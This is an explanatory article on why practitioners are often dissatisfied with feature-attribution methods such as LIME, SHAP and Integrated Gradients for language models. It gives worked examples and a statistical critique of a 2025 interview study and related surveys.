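# Practitioner satisfaction with explainability methods for language models, and why it is low

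## What feature attribution tools do and who uses them

Explainability methods are techniques for showing why a machine learning model gave a particular output. The most common kind in industry is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input (for text, each word or piece of a word) for its influence on the result. SHAP and LIME are the best-known feature attribution tools. People who use them on text are often unhappy with them. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 experts from companies and universities, 11 of whom said their methods were not "sufficient" for their goals.

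### Language models and the reasons for explaining them

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers developers tune on large amounts of text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text classifier built on such a model takes in a whole text and returns a probability for each of a few fixed labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. A text generator, such as a chatbot, returns a probability for every token that might come next, adds one of those tokens to the text, and repeats the process. There is therefore a separate probability to explain for each token of a generator's answer, compared with only one for a classifier's.

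Nobody can tell why a language model produced an output just by reading the millions or billions of numbers inside it. For some tasks, developers can instead choose a model simple enough to inspect, such as a short decision tree, but Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that no such design is known for large language models. That leaves post-hoc explanation, in which developers use a separate procedure to explain the output of a model that has already been trained.

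Most of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed wanted to justify outputs to someone else. They worked on tasks such as matching CVs to jobs, detecting hate speech and assessing insurance claims, and some described clients, including doctors and patients, who fear relying on a model whose outputs are unexplained. Others wanted to find out why a model had made an unexpected decision so that they could fix it. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners a similar question and let them pick several answers. Trust and understanding patterns in data were each chosen by 58.8 percent, debugging by 52.9 percent, and compliance with regulations by only 8.8 percent, or three people. Even so, the European Union's AI Act, in the version on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, entitles people significantly affected by certain high-risk systems to "clear and meaningful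 explanations" from the organisation that made the decision.

These goals partly conflict. A developer looking for a fault needs accurate information about the model, even if the display is untidy. A client or a rejected job applicant needs an explanation that someone without training can follow.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME assumes that a complicated model behaves simply near a given input, even if it doesn't elsewhere. It needs no access to the model's internals, only the ability to send in texts and record the outputs.

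For a given text, LIME makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of words deleted, and records the model's output for every copy. It then weights each copy by its closeness to the original. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy z and the original text, and σ is a width that determines how fast the weight falls off. Last, it fits a linear model g, a sum of one coefficient per remaining word plus a constant, by making this total as small as possible:

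Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here f(z) is the real model's output for the copy and g(z) is the linear model's estimate. The coefficients are the scores the user sees. To keep the result readable, LIME gives a coefficient to at most K words.

To show the arithmetic, suppose a sentiment classifier gives the text "not good" a 0.1 probability of being positive, "good" alone 0.9, "not" alone 0.4, and the empty text 0.5. Suppose also that LIME gives the full text a weight of 1, each one-word copy 0.5, and the empty text 0.25 (round numbers, for illustration).

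| Words kept | Model's probability of "positive" | LIME's weight | Linear model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

The best-fitting linear model has a constant of 0.81, a coefficient of −0.57 for "not" and one of −0.07 for "good". The score for "good" is negative because most of the weight is close to the full text, where "not" is present, and there the word "good" lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.1. If all four copies counted equally, the same procedure would give −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good". So the sign of a score can depend on the width σ, which many users will leave at its default. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain more generally that nobody has specified what aspect of an explanation the choice of neighbourhood should control.

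LIME can be very useful for debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was an older and simpler kind of model than a language model, and it got 94 percent of held-out posts right. For one post, LIME gave high scores to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was relying on a quirk of the data, which could not be detected from its accuracy alone.

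### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from a problem in game theory: how to divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the parts of the input as the players and the change in the model's output as the payout. The score of token i is its Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

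The sum runs over every set S of tokens that leaves out token i, including the empty set. The number of tokens in the text is n, and |S| is the number in S. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is defined as 1. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the tokens in S are present, and v(S ∪ {i}) is its output when token i is added. The second bracket is the difference that token i makes when added to S. The first bracket is the weight given to that difference, which equals the share of all possible orders of adding the tokens in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

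With two tokens there are only two orders, so each context counts for one half:

φ(not) = ½ × (0.4 − 0.5) + ½ × (0.1 − 0.9) = −0.05 − 0.40 = −0.45

φ(good) = ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) + ½ × (0.1 − 0.4) = 0.20 − 0.15 = +0.05

The two scores sum to −0.40, the change from the output with no words (0.5, the base value) to the output for the full text (0.1). Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that a missing feature get a score of zero, and that a feature's score never fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context. Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet all three conditions. This is a strong result about how to divide the output among features, but it does not settle whether an average over contexts is what a user wanted to know.

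In practice SHAP has to approximate. Two tokens have four subsets, but twenty have more than a million, and most models cannot accept a text with tokens missing, so the tool has to substitute something for them. A widely used approximation, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's linear fit with different weights. It gives infinite weight to the full and the empty text, and weights the other copies by how many tokens they keep. On the "not good" example, this forces the linear model to match 0.1 and 0.5 exactly and returns −0.45 and +0.05.

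SHAP's *text plot* shows practitioners the scores as colors on the input text. In the documentation's example, a sentiment model rates a film review, and the plot highlights the parts that raise the output in red and those that lower it in blue. A bar above the review runs from a base value of −2.17 to a final value of 3.63, in log-odds (a rescaled probability). As expected, "lovable" and "impressive" get large positive scores, though the largest, 2.49, belongs to "But". The sentence "Many of the jokes fall flat." gets a single score of −0.775, because the tool saves time by treating some stretches of text as one unit. For a model that generates text, the tool scores the input again for every output token. The documentation's example translates one English sentence into Spanish, with 21 input tokens and 20 output tokens on display, so a complete explanation has 420 scores.

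### Integrated Gradients

LIME and SHAP are perturbation-based methods, which change the input and observe how the output changes. Gradient-based methods need access to the model's internals to compute the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input number changes by a tiny amount. For text, the input numbers are each token's embedding, the list of values the model uses to represent that token.

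The gradient at the input itself can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input would get no credit, although it accounts for the whole rise. Their method, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients all the way along a straight line from a neutral starting point, the baseline, to the actual input:

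IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

F is the model's output, x the input and x′ the baseline, for which the paper recommends an embedding of all zeros in text models. The number α gives the position on the line from the baseline, at 0, to the input, at 1. The fraction inside the integral is the gradient at that point, and xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the total change in input number i along the line. Summing the results over a token's embedding gives the token's score. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points along the line, usually 20 to 300, though the paper's translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

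As with SHAP, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. If the baseline for "not good" gives 0.5, the two scores sum to −0.4. How that total divides between the words depends on the model's output at the points in between, as well as on the four probabilities. In the simplest case, the output is a smooth blend of the four known values, F = 0.5 − 0.1a + 0.4b − 0.7ab, where a and b measure how far "not" and "good" are present. Along the line from the baseline to the input, a and b both equal α, so the gradients are −0.1 − 0.7α and 0.4 − 0.7α. Their averages are −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good", the same as the Shapley values.

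Attribution methods may disagree about real networks, as they do about some simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one along the entire line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number half. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

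### Faithfulness, plausibility and simplicity

People often use "good explanation" to mean several different qualities. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, from plausibility, how convincing the explanation is to people. Another quality is simplicity, how easily the intended reader understands the explanation. LIME limits the number of words in an explanation to keep it simple, because nobody can take in hundreds of weighted words even if every weight is right. When Dhaini and colleagues asked what makes an explanation useful, people in different fields gave some of the same answers, including faithfulness and ease of understanding.

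The "not good" example shows how an explanation can become less faithful as it is simplified. The list of all four probabilities is a completely faithful account of how the classifier responds to deleting these words, but it is short only because the text is short. A ten-word text would need 1,024 lines. The two Shapley values are much more compact, but they lose information. A user who sees +0.05 next to "good" would reasonably expect deleting the word to lower the probability from 0.1 to 0.05, but deleting it raises the probability to 0.4. The score is correct as an average of +0.4 (when "good" stands alone) and −0.3 (when it follows "not"), but no single number can convey both. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes this as a general limit of scores for individual tokens and reviews methods that score pairs of tokens or phrases instead.

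The loss can hide the difference between two models. A second classifier might ignore the word "good" and give 0.1 whenever "not" is present and 0.5 otherwise. Its Shapley values for "not good" would be −0.40 and 0, almost the same as the original classifier's. But it would give the text "good" a score of 0.5, while the original would give it 0.9.

An explanation can also be given in words, such as "the model rated this as negative because 'not' reverses 'good'". Most people would find this simple explanation convincing. It is a fair account of the original classifier but false for the one that ignores "good". Both classifiers give "not good" the same 0.1, so a reader who sees only the text, the output and the explanation cannot tell which case applies. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They reason that people who understood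 the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it, so human ratings measure plausibility.

Researchers still confuse faithfulness with plausibility. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared SHAP, Integrated Gradients and an attention-based method on a small sentiment classifier, and assessed faithfulness by whether the highlighted tokens "plausibly influence" the prediction. This tests plausibility under Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions, so the paper's finding that Integrated Gradients is the most faithful of the three should carry little weight.

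A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would trust the nicer-looking explanations, but they would learn nothing true about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so someone can always find an input on which it fails. It is more practical to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

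### What interviews and surveys can show

To learn about satisfaction with these tools, Dhaini and colleagues used semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher prepares questions but can reword or reorder them and follow up on interesting answers. They then transcribed the recordings and grouped the answers into themes. Such interviews are good at bringing out reasons, including ones the researchers had not thought of, but poor at showing how common an opinion is. With 15 participants, one changed answer moves a percentage by almost seven points, and Dhaini and colleagues caution against generalising from their percentages.

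Everyone in a survey answers the same written questions, so the answers are easier to count and compare, but researchers have less chance to clarify what a respondent meant. A larger sample helps only if the respondents resemble the wider profession. Moshkovitz and colleagues had 34 respondents, and acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part.

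Interviews and surveys are also limited to what people report. A practitioner may be content with scores that look sensible but are unfaithful, or dissatisfied with faithful scores because no client can understand them. Telling these cases apart takes experiments on both the methods and the people who read their output.

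## The 2025 interview study: 11 of 15 experts called their methods insufficient

Dhaini and colleagues published their interview study in October 2025, in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society. Three of the four researchers work at the Technical University of Munich and the fourth at the software company SAP. The study covers natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with text and speech. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had yet studied how practitioners in that field use explainability methods.

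### Who took part

The team looked for people with at least two years' experience in explainable NLP. They began with referrals and contacts from earlier research, searched for more specialists on sites such as LinkedIn, and checked each candidate's background before contacting them. Of the 94 people they contacted, 14 were interested, and a referral during the interviews added one more.

Dhaini and colleagues interviewed ten experts from industry and five from universities. The participants worked in nine countries, with five of the 15 in Germany. Seven of the industry experts were data scientists, two were machine learning engineers, and one oversaw models at a financial company. Half of the ten worked for software companies. Experience in NLP ranged from two to ten years, with a median of four.

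The experts interviewed build, oversee or study models. The study did not include any of the doctors, patients or job applicants who might have to rely on the explanations. An expert's report that clients cannot follow an explanation is therefore second-hand evidence, though the expert probably had to deal with the confusion.

### Questions and coding

The interviews took place on Zoom between December 2023 and September 2024, all in English and each with two researchers present. Participants received the questions in advance. The researchers first asked about their background and how they defined "explainability" and "interpretability". They then asked why the participants used explainability methods, what makes an explanation good, which methods they used, and whether those methods were sufficient. The last main topic was the challenges of using the methods in practice and possible solutions.

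The team drew these questions from themes in earlier research, so it is a little less surprising that many of the answers resemble what researchers had already written.

Dhaini and colleagues analysed the transcripts using reflexive thematic analysis, a method developed by psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke. Researchers attach short labels, called codes, to passages of text, then group related codes into themes. For instance, they might label one remark "slow explanations" and another "not enough memory", and put both under a theme about computing resources. The team read the transcripts several times, adding codes when the existing ones did not fit, and settled disagreements by discussion.

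Braun and Clarke argue in the University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions about thematic analysis* that this kind of coding can be superficial or insightful but not right or wrong, so they see no point in scoring how often two coders agree. Dhaini and colleagues accept that another team might have arrived at different themes, so their list of challenges is one team's reading of the interviews. The satisfaction result depends much less on interpretation, because everyone answered the same question.

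### What the experts used, and whether it was "sufficient"

Seven of the 15 experts worked on projects where explainability was a main requirement, including some in finance, medicine and matching CVs to jobs. For five it was an additional feature, and for three it was neither. Thirteen of the 15 said one of their goals was to justify outputs or to help people understand and trust them.

Eight experts named SHAP, seven named LIME, and six named gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients. A few also used other methods, mostly to compare explanations or to get a different type. These included decision trees and scores taken from a model's attention weights (internal numbers that control how much the model draws on each token).

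According to the paper, all 15 experts used SHAP, LIME "or both", but the counts of eight and seven add up to 15, which would mean that nobody used both. Perhaps some experts used both tools and mentioned only one. Braun and Clarke warn that when an interviewee does not bring up a subject, researchers cannot tell what that person would have said about it. The counts show that SHAP and LIME were the usual choices, but not which was more popular.

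The researchers then asked whether the methods were sufficient, given the expert's motivation and goals. Four said yes and 11 said no.

This is a rough measure of satisfaction, because a yes-or-no answer does not distinguish someone who finds SHAP almost good enough from someone who finds it worthless. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) offers a more detailed measure, a questionnaire in which users rate eight statements from 1 to 5. The statements include one about understanding how the tool works, one about whether the explanation is useful for the user's goals, and one about knowing when to trust the tool. A practitioner could give SHAP a 4 for understanding and a 2 for usefulness, so researchers would know where to look for the problem.

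The wording of the question matters too. "Is this sufficient for your goals?" invites a "no" from anyone who can think of an important improvement, while "Are you satisfied with this?" might get more favourable answers. The paper paraphrases its question instead of quoting it. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires researchers to disclose the exact wording of their questions, including the scripts of semi-structured interviews. This version of the code is newer than the study and binds opinion researchers, so it serves only as a comparison here.

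An expert can find a method insufficient but still useful. All 15 had used these methods in their work, and one said they had helped show why a model accepted or rejected insurance claims.

The study was probably not designed mainly to measure satisfaction. One of its two research questions concerns goals and methods, and the other concerns challenges and solutions. In a related bachelor's thesis, *Investigating the Status Quo of Explainable NLP in Practice*, the study's third author, Rabets, planned interviews about how far industry had adopted explainable NLP and what helped or hindered adoption. That may be why the study gives so little detail about its best-known result.

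### Ten challenges and seven proposed solutions

For the challenges, Dhaini and colleagues relied mainly on the industry experts. They sorted the answers into six categories.

| Category | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Concepts and theory | No agreed definitions, standards or guidelines; explanations that make sense to the expert but not to colleagues or clients; unclear legal requirements |
| Computing resources | High computing and memory costs; delays that get in the way of real-time use; language models too large for the usual methods |
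| Performance | Models that are explainable by design often perform worse |
| Evaluation | No agreed way to judge the quality of an explanation or to compare methods |
| Tools | Poorly maintained software libraries |
| Language and domain | Worse explanations for languages other than English; experts without the subject knowledge to interpret an explanation |

(The total comes to ten if the last row counts as one challenge.)

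The paper does not report how many experts raised each challenge. It describes evaluation and loss of performance as "common" challenges, but reports trouble with software libraries from only "some" experts. This wording is only a hint about the challenges' relative importance.

Some of the challenges have little to do with the quality of the explanations. A company could have a perfectly faithful and readable explanation and still not know what the EU's AI Act requires of it. An engineer with no medical training might not understand an explanation full of medical terms.

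Most of the experts' seven proposals directly address their complaints. They asked for methods that need less memory and time, explanations adapted to each kind of user, and a precise statement of what regulations require. To make evaluation easier, they suggested standard benchmarks and datasets with human-written reasons for each correct answer. They also wanted someone to maintain the existing software and extend it from classification to tasks such as text generation. The last proposal was an open-source platform for sharing explainability tools and data, similar to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models.

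Fifteen interviews may well be enough to find most of the important challenges. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a methods guide, reports that most themes typically appear within 12 interviews when participants are fairly similar. Dhaini and colleagues' participants were quite varied, so 12 may be too low a benchmark. The team also noticed no new themes in their later interviews and took this as a sign that they could stop. Clarke and Braun (2019), in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, reject this stopping rule for reflexive thematic analysis because they think researchers create themes by interpreting the data and so can always find new ones.

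### How many of the practitioners were dissatisfied

Dhaini and colleagues report low satisfaction among "73% of interviewees". The 15 interviewees include academics, and the paper does not break down the answers by group, so the figure is not specific to people in industry.

Only four of the 15 experts were satisfied, so between six and ten of the ten industry experts were dissatisfied, depending on how many of those four worked in industry rather than academia.

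The paper's limitations section, however, gives the sample as nine practitioners and six people from research institutions. The difference is probably a data scientist at a start-up described as an "R&D Lab", who is listed under industry in the table of participants. If there were nine practitioners, between five and nine of them were dissatisfied.

| Satisfied experts who came from industry | Dissatisfied, if 10 were from industry | Dissatisfied, if 9 were from industry | Dissatisfied academics, out of 5 or 6 |
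|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 9 | 1 of 5, or 2 of 6 |
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 9 | 2 of 5, or 3 of 6 |
| 2 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 5, or 4 of 6 |
| 3 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 5, or 5 of 6 |
| 4 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 5, or 6 of 6 |

So the paper's counts are enough to establish that a majority of the practitioners were dissatisfied, however the answers were distributed. They are not enough to establish the size of that majority, or whether practitioners were more or less satisfied than academics. Practitioners are much less satisfied than academics in the top row of the table and much more satisfied in the bottom row.

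By the same arithmetic, between four and eight of the eight experts who named SHAP were dissatisfied, as were between three and seven of the seven who named LIME. As few as three of the seven experts who had explainability as a main requirement may have been dissatisfied. The study therefore cannot show that experts were less satisfied with SHAP than with LIME, or that satisfaction was lower among experts with that requirement.

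### How far the result applies to other people

If the 15 experts were a random sample from a large population of similar experts, chance alone could make them more or less satisfied than that population. A 95 percent confidence interval shows how large this difference might be. If researchers drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true share of the population that calls its methods insufficient.

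For small samples, a good choice is the Wilson interval. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that it works well for almost any sample size and proportion. Its limits are

[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 11/15 and n = 15, this becomes

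(0.733 + 0.128 ± 0.258) / 1.256

which gives 0.48 and 0.89. So even with a random sample, the share of dissatisfied experts in the population could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 89 percent. The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 51 to 96 percent and would suggest, on weak grounds, that a majority in the population must be dissatisfied.

The uncertainty is even greater for practitioners alone. If six of the ten were dissatisfied, the Wilson interval is 31 to 83 percent, and if all ten were, it is 72 to 100 percent. Nobody outside the research team knows the actual number, so any figure above about 31 percent is compatible with the data.

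The interval accounts only for random sampling error, but the sample was not random. The team found people through their own contacts, referrals and internet searches, and 80 of the 94 they wrote to did not take part. Those 80 may have had quite different opinions. Without any assumptions about them, the share of dissatisfied people among everyone the team approached could be anywhere from 12 to 96 percent. The true range is surely narrower, but there is no way to calculate by how much.

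AAPOR allows researchers to publish a measure of precision for such samples only if they describe the statistical model behind it and how they validated its assumptions. Dhaini and colleagues have no such model, so they were right not to give an interval. The Wilson interval here mainly shows that 15 people would be too few even under ideal conditions.

It is unclear whether the selection of participants made the result too favourable or too harsh. The team accepted only people with experience of explainability, so it may have missed practitioners who tried SHAP once, disliked it and never used it again, which would make the sample too favourable. But specialists are more likely than ordinary users to know about the flaws researchers have found in these methods, and may be harder to please. The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues covered a different group and had different results.

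The researchers' own plans may also have influenced the results. The Technical University of Munich's *Explainability Tool for NLP-based AI Systems (XplainNLP)* describes a project to build an interactive framework that combines several explainability methods. Software Campus, the German government programme that supported the interviews, also funds this project. People who hope to build a better tool have a reason to ask about the failings of existing ones. Nothing in the interview paper suggests that the researchers steered the answers, but it would be useful for a team with no tool of its own to replicate the study.

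Dhaini and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They call the sample modest, say the results do not extend to fields they did not investigate, and note that interviewing only in English may have excluded some people. They also note that people's accounts of their own work are subjective. Yet in their advice to regulators, they write that SHAP and LIME do not meet the expectations of practitioners "(and potentially laypeople's)". They interviewed no laypeople, and their evidence about practitioners in general is weaker than this sentence implies.

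### Why the experts were dissatisfied

The study does not record why each of the 11 experts answered "not sufficient". It includes two other kinds of evidence that are easy to mistake for their reasons.

The first is the list of qualities the experts want in an explanation, above all faithfulness and simplicity. An expert may value faithfulness, believe that SHAP already provides it, and be dissatisfied only because SHAP takes too long to run. The paper does not report how many experts named each quality, or how many of those experts were dissatisfied.

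The list of challenges is closer to what is needed because it consists of actual complaints. But the researchers asked about the challenges of working with explainable models in general, and a person can run into a challenge without considering the method insufficient. Someone may complain that the SHAP library is badly maintained and still get everything they want from the scores. The four satisfied experts may also have contributed to the list.

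The experts' wishes and complaints plausibly explain much of their dissatisfaction. If experts want faithful explanations, and experiments show that their methods are often unfaithful, then unfaithfulness is a likely cause. This is an inference, and it is weaker if practitioners do not notice the unfaithfulness.

The paper lists each participant's goals under an anonymous number but does not do the same for the answers about satisfaction. If it did, readers could check whether people who wanted to debug a model were less satisfied than people who wanted to reassure a client. A follow-up question, such as "What would have to change for you to say yes?", would have been even more useful.

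### Mostly text classifiers

Most of the uses the experts described were classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech, depression or misinformation. SHAP and LIME are well suited to these because there is a single output to explain. Two participants worked on machine translation, which involves generating text, but the paper does not report their answers separately.

We can therefore learn little from the 11 negative answers about explaining chatbots and other large generative models. The experts listed the size of such models as a reason why the usual methods become infeasible, but they were referring to SHAP and LIME. The interviews hardly cover methods designed for large models.

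SHAP and LIME probably disappoint people even more on chatbots than on classifiers, because they fit chatbots less well. But someone who runs a chatbot may use different methods and want different things from an explanation, such as the source of a factual claim. The interviews also ended in September 2024, and the models and the methods for explaining them have changed a lot since then.

Dhaini and colleagues expect practitioners to rely less on SHAP and LIME as they adopt larger models, and plan to study how practitioners work with those models. They also suggest that many tasks do not need a large model. A company that only needs a model to sort insurance claims may be able to use a smaller one, for which the established methods are still practical.

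## What other surveys and interviews found

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 users of post-hoc explanations how much their method had helped them achieve their goals. Twenty-six answered "significantly" or "moderately", and only one answered "not at all". Dhaini and colleagues' experts, by contrast, mostly considered their methods insufficient. Both findings could be right, because the two teams asked different questions of quite different people. Studies of doctors, data scientists and other users of explainability methods help explain how.

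### A survey in which most users reported benefits

In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, each respondent described a recent project that involved an explainability method. They reported whom the explanations were for, why they chose the method, how they checked the explanations, how much the method helped, and what problems they had. Forty-three people responded. The main results leave out the nine who had used only interpretable models, which are simple enough to inspect directly.

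Fifteen of the other 34 (44.1 percent) answered that the method "helped significantly", 11 (32.4 percent) "moderately", five (14.7 percent) "slightly", and one (2.9 percent) "not at all". The remaining two chose "not applicable".

The survey provides almost no information about satisfaction in industry. Only six of the 34 respondents (17.6 percent) worked in industry, compared with 24 in academia, and the paper does not break down the answers by employer. All six could be among the eight people who did not report at least moderate help, or all six could have found their method significantly helpful.

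It is also hard to tell which methods the respondents were happy with, because they could choose several and the paper does not report how helpful each one was. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, in 16 different versions. Ten had used methods that describe a model in terms of concepts, nine had used counterfactual explanations (changes to the input that would have altered the output), and eight had used explanations produced with a language model. The paper also does not report how many projects involved text.

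Eighteen respondents chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 because it was popular. Only 10 gave rigorous research as a reason. So the popularity of SHAP and LIME is weak evidence that their users think highly of them.

Many of the same people who reported benefits must also have had problems, because the problems were common:

| Challenge | Users of post-hoc methods (34) | Users of interpretable models only (9) |
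|---|---|---|
| Not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation | 15 | 3 |
| Difficulty understanding the results or explaining them to end users | 15 | 3 |
| Difficulty fitting the method into existing work | 13 | 3 |
| Lack of computing resources or data | 10 | 0 |
| Unclear how to choose the method's parameters | 9 | 3 |
| Not knowing which method to choose | 8 | 1 |
| No easy ready-made implementation | 4 | 0 |

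Of the 34 people, 26 reported that explanations helped at least moderately, and 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality. These groups add up to 41, so at least seven people found explanations helpful without knowing how to tell whether they were any good.

Respondents who checked whether explanations were correct often used methods that cannot establish faithfulness. The most common method, which 15 people used, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, but this tests plausibility. For example, if a medical model relies on a hospital's name instead of the symptoms, a faithful explanation will look wrong to a doctor. Twelve respondents used a quantitative measure and four ran a user study. Eight did not check correctness, and five of those assumed that the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

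The nine people who had used only interpretable models were more satisfied. Seven reported significant help and two reported moderate help. This fits the idea that people prefer explanations they do not have to verify, but the group is very small. If both groups were equally likely to report significant help, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 13 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test). People with interpretable models may also have had easier problems. The result offers little practical help to people who work with large language models, because no interpretable design for them is known.

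### Doctors and policy researchers who wanted more

*Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) reports half-hour interviews with 26 people who regularly used explainability methods. Fourteen were doctors who also did research and used models to diagnose diseases. The other 12 were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. Both groups were closer to expert users of explanations than to practitioners who build and run models. The paper mentions no text models, and medical and financial models of this kind usually work on tables or images.

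All 26 participants had used tools such as LIME and SHAP, and 12 had also used gradient-based methods. They typically looked at the five to eight features with the most influence on a prediction. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, but nobody claimed to understand how any other method worked.

All 26 people interviewed liked that the explanations gave them some understanding of a deep learning model, and 21 liked seeing which features counted for or against a prediction. But 24 disliked not knowing how accurate an explanation was. One said, "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!" and described a constant worry about relying on a wrong explanation or ignoring a right one. Twenty-five disliked being unable to hold a conversation with the system, and 21 wanted explanations for whole subgroups, such as a type of patient, as well as for single cases.

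These counts are surprisingly high for answers to open questions. According to the paper, 24 of the 26 brought up interactive dialogue before the interviewers did, and the paper then proposes a dialogue system. It does not describe how the team coded or counted the answers. It would be good for another team to replicate the result, especially for the complaint about conversation. The complaint about accuracy is easier to believe because 15 of the 34 respondents to the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues had a similar problem.

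Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that domain experts are not satisfied with existing kinds of explanation, even though all 26 participants liked something about them. All 26 might have said yes if the interviewers had asked whether the explanations help, but 25 might have said no if asked whether they are enough.

### Practitioners who have to explain models to other people

The next two studies show where the methods fall short at work, though they did not measure satisfaction. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. Most participants were data scientists, and all had at least two years' experience with machine learning. Three listed NLP among their skills, but none of the systems they worked on was clearly a text system. The systems' uses included face recognition, cars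 and property.

Ten of the 14 had trouble communicating with non-technical people, such as business teams, regulators and customers. One called the knowledge gap "the biggest gripe in the industry". Seven complained that there was no standard approach, so they had to decide what to do project by project. Six themselves found complex models hard to understand. Those who used SHAP and LIME mainly used them to explain models to technical colleagues, and had no standard method for end users. One data scientist said SHAP values have limitations and may not give a full explanation.

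Some of the participants' concerns would remain even if the explanations were perfect. Nine saw a conflict between explaining a system and keeping it secure or private. One gave the example of a model that detects car insurance fraud. If the insurer explains exactly why a claim looked fraudulent, the next fraudster can avoid those signs. Seven saw a conflict between explainability and accuracy, since a model may have to be simpler to be explained.

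Habiba and colleagues specialize in requirements engineering, which establishes what a system has to do and for whom. Just before each interview, they showed slides about how this field relates to explainability, which could have led participants to think of problems with stakeholders before technical faults in SHAP. However, the difficulty of explaining results to other people also tied for first in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, whose participants had not seen the slides.

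Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) covered a much broader subject in *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems*. They interviewed 42 people about anything that lowers the quality of machine learning systems and analyzed 36 of the interviews (37 according to the abstract). Fourteen of the 42 worked for MoovAI, a Montreal company that partnered in the research, and the team found most of the others through GitHub.

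Only one of the 42 interviewees reported using explainability techniques in production to increase trustworthiness. Others may have used methods such as SHAP without mentioning them, since the interview guide followed the stages of building a model, from data collection to maintenance, and apparently had no section on explainability. Some may also have used them only during development, where they can help find faults before customers see the model.

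The interviewees who did discuss explanations had two complaints. Four said it was hard to explain a model's predictions to users or business stakeholders, because the tools' output takes technical knowledge to interpret. Three distrusted the output itself. One of them had seen SHAP-style scores with the opposite sign from what common sense suggested, and said this produced "more questions than answers". Another thought the explanations got worse as the number of features grew. That would be a bad sign for language models, which can have thousands of tokens in their input, but it is one person's impression of other kinds of data. (The data problems that the team could assign to a type of data all involved tables or images.)

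A strange score may also mean that the model has learned something strange. A practitioner who cannot tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault will probably be dissatisfied either way.

In a follow-up questionnaire, Côté and colleagues asked 21 practitioners how often they encountered each of 18 quality issues. Both complaints about explanations were in the more frequent group, along with 11 of the other 16 issues, so explainability was a common problem but not an unusually common one.

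Some interviewees had found substitutes for explanations. One, who worked on a system that predicts house prices, showed users the prices of similar houses on the market so they could judge the prediction themselves. Another recommended showing how accurate the model had been on similar cases. Neither display explains what the model did, but either may help clients decide whether to rely on the prediction, which is what they wanted.

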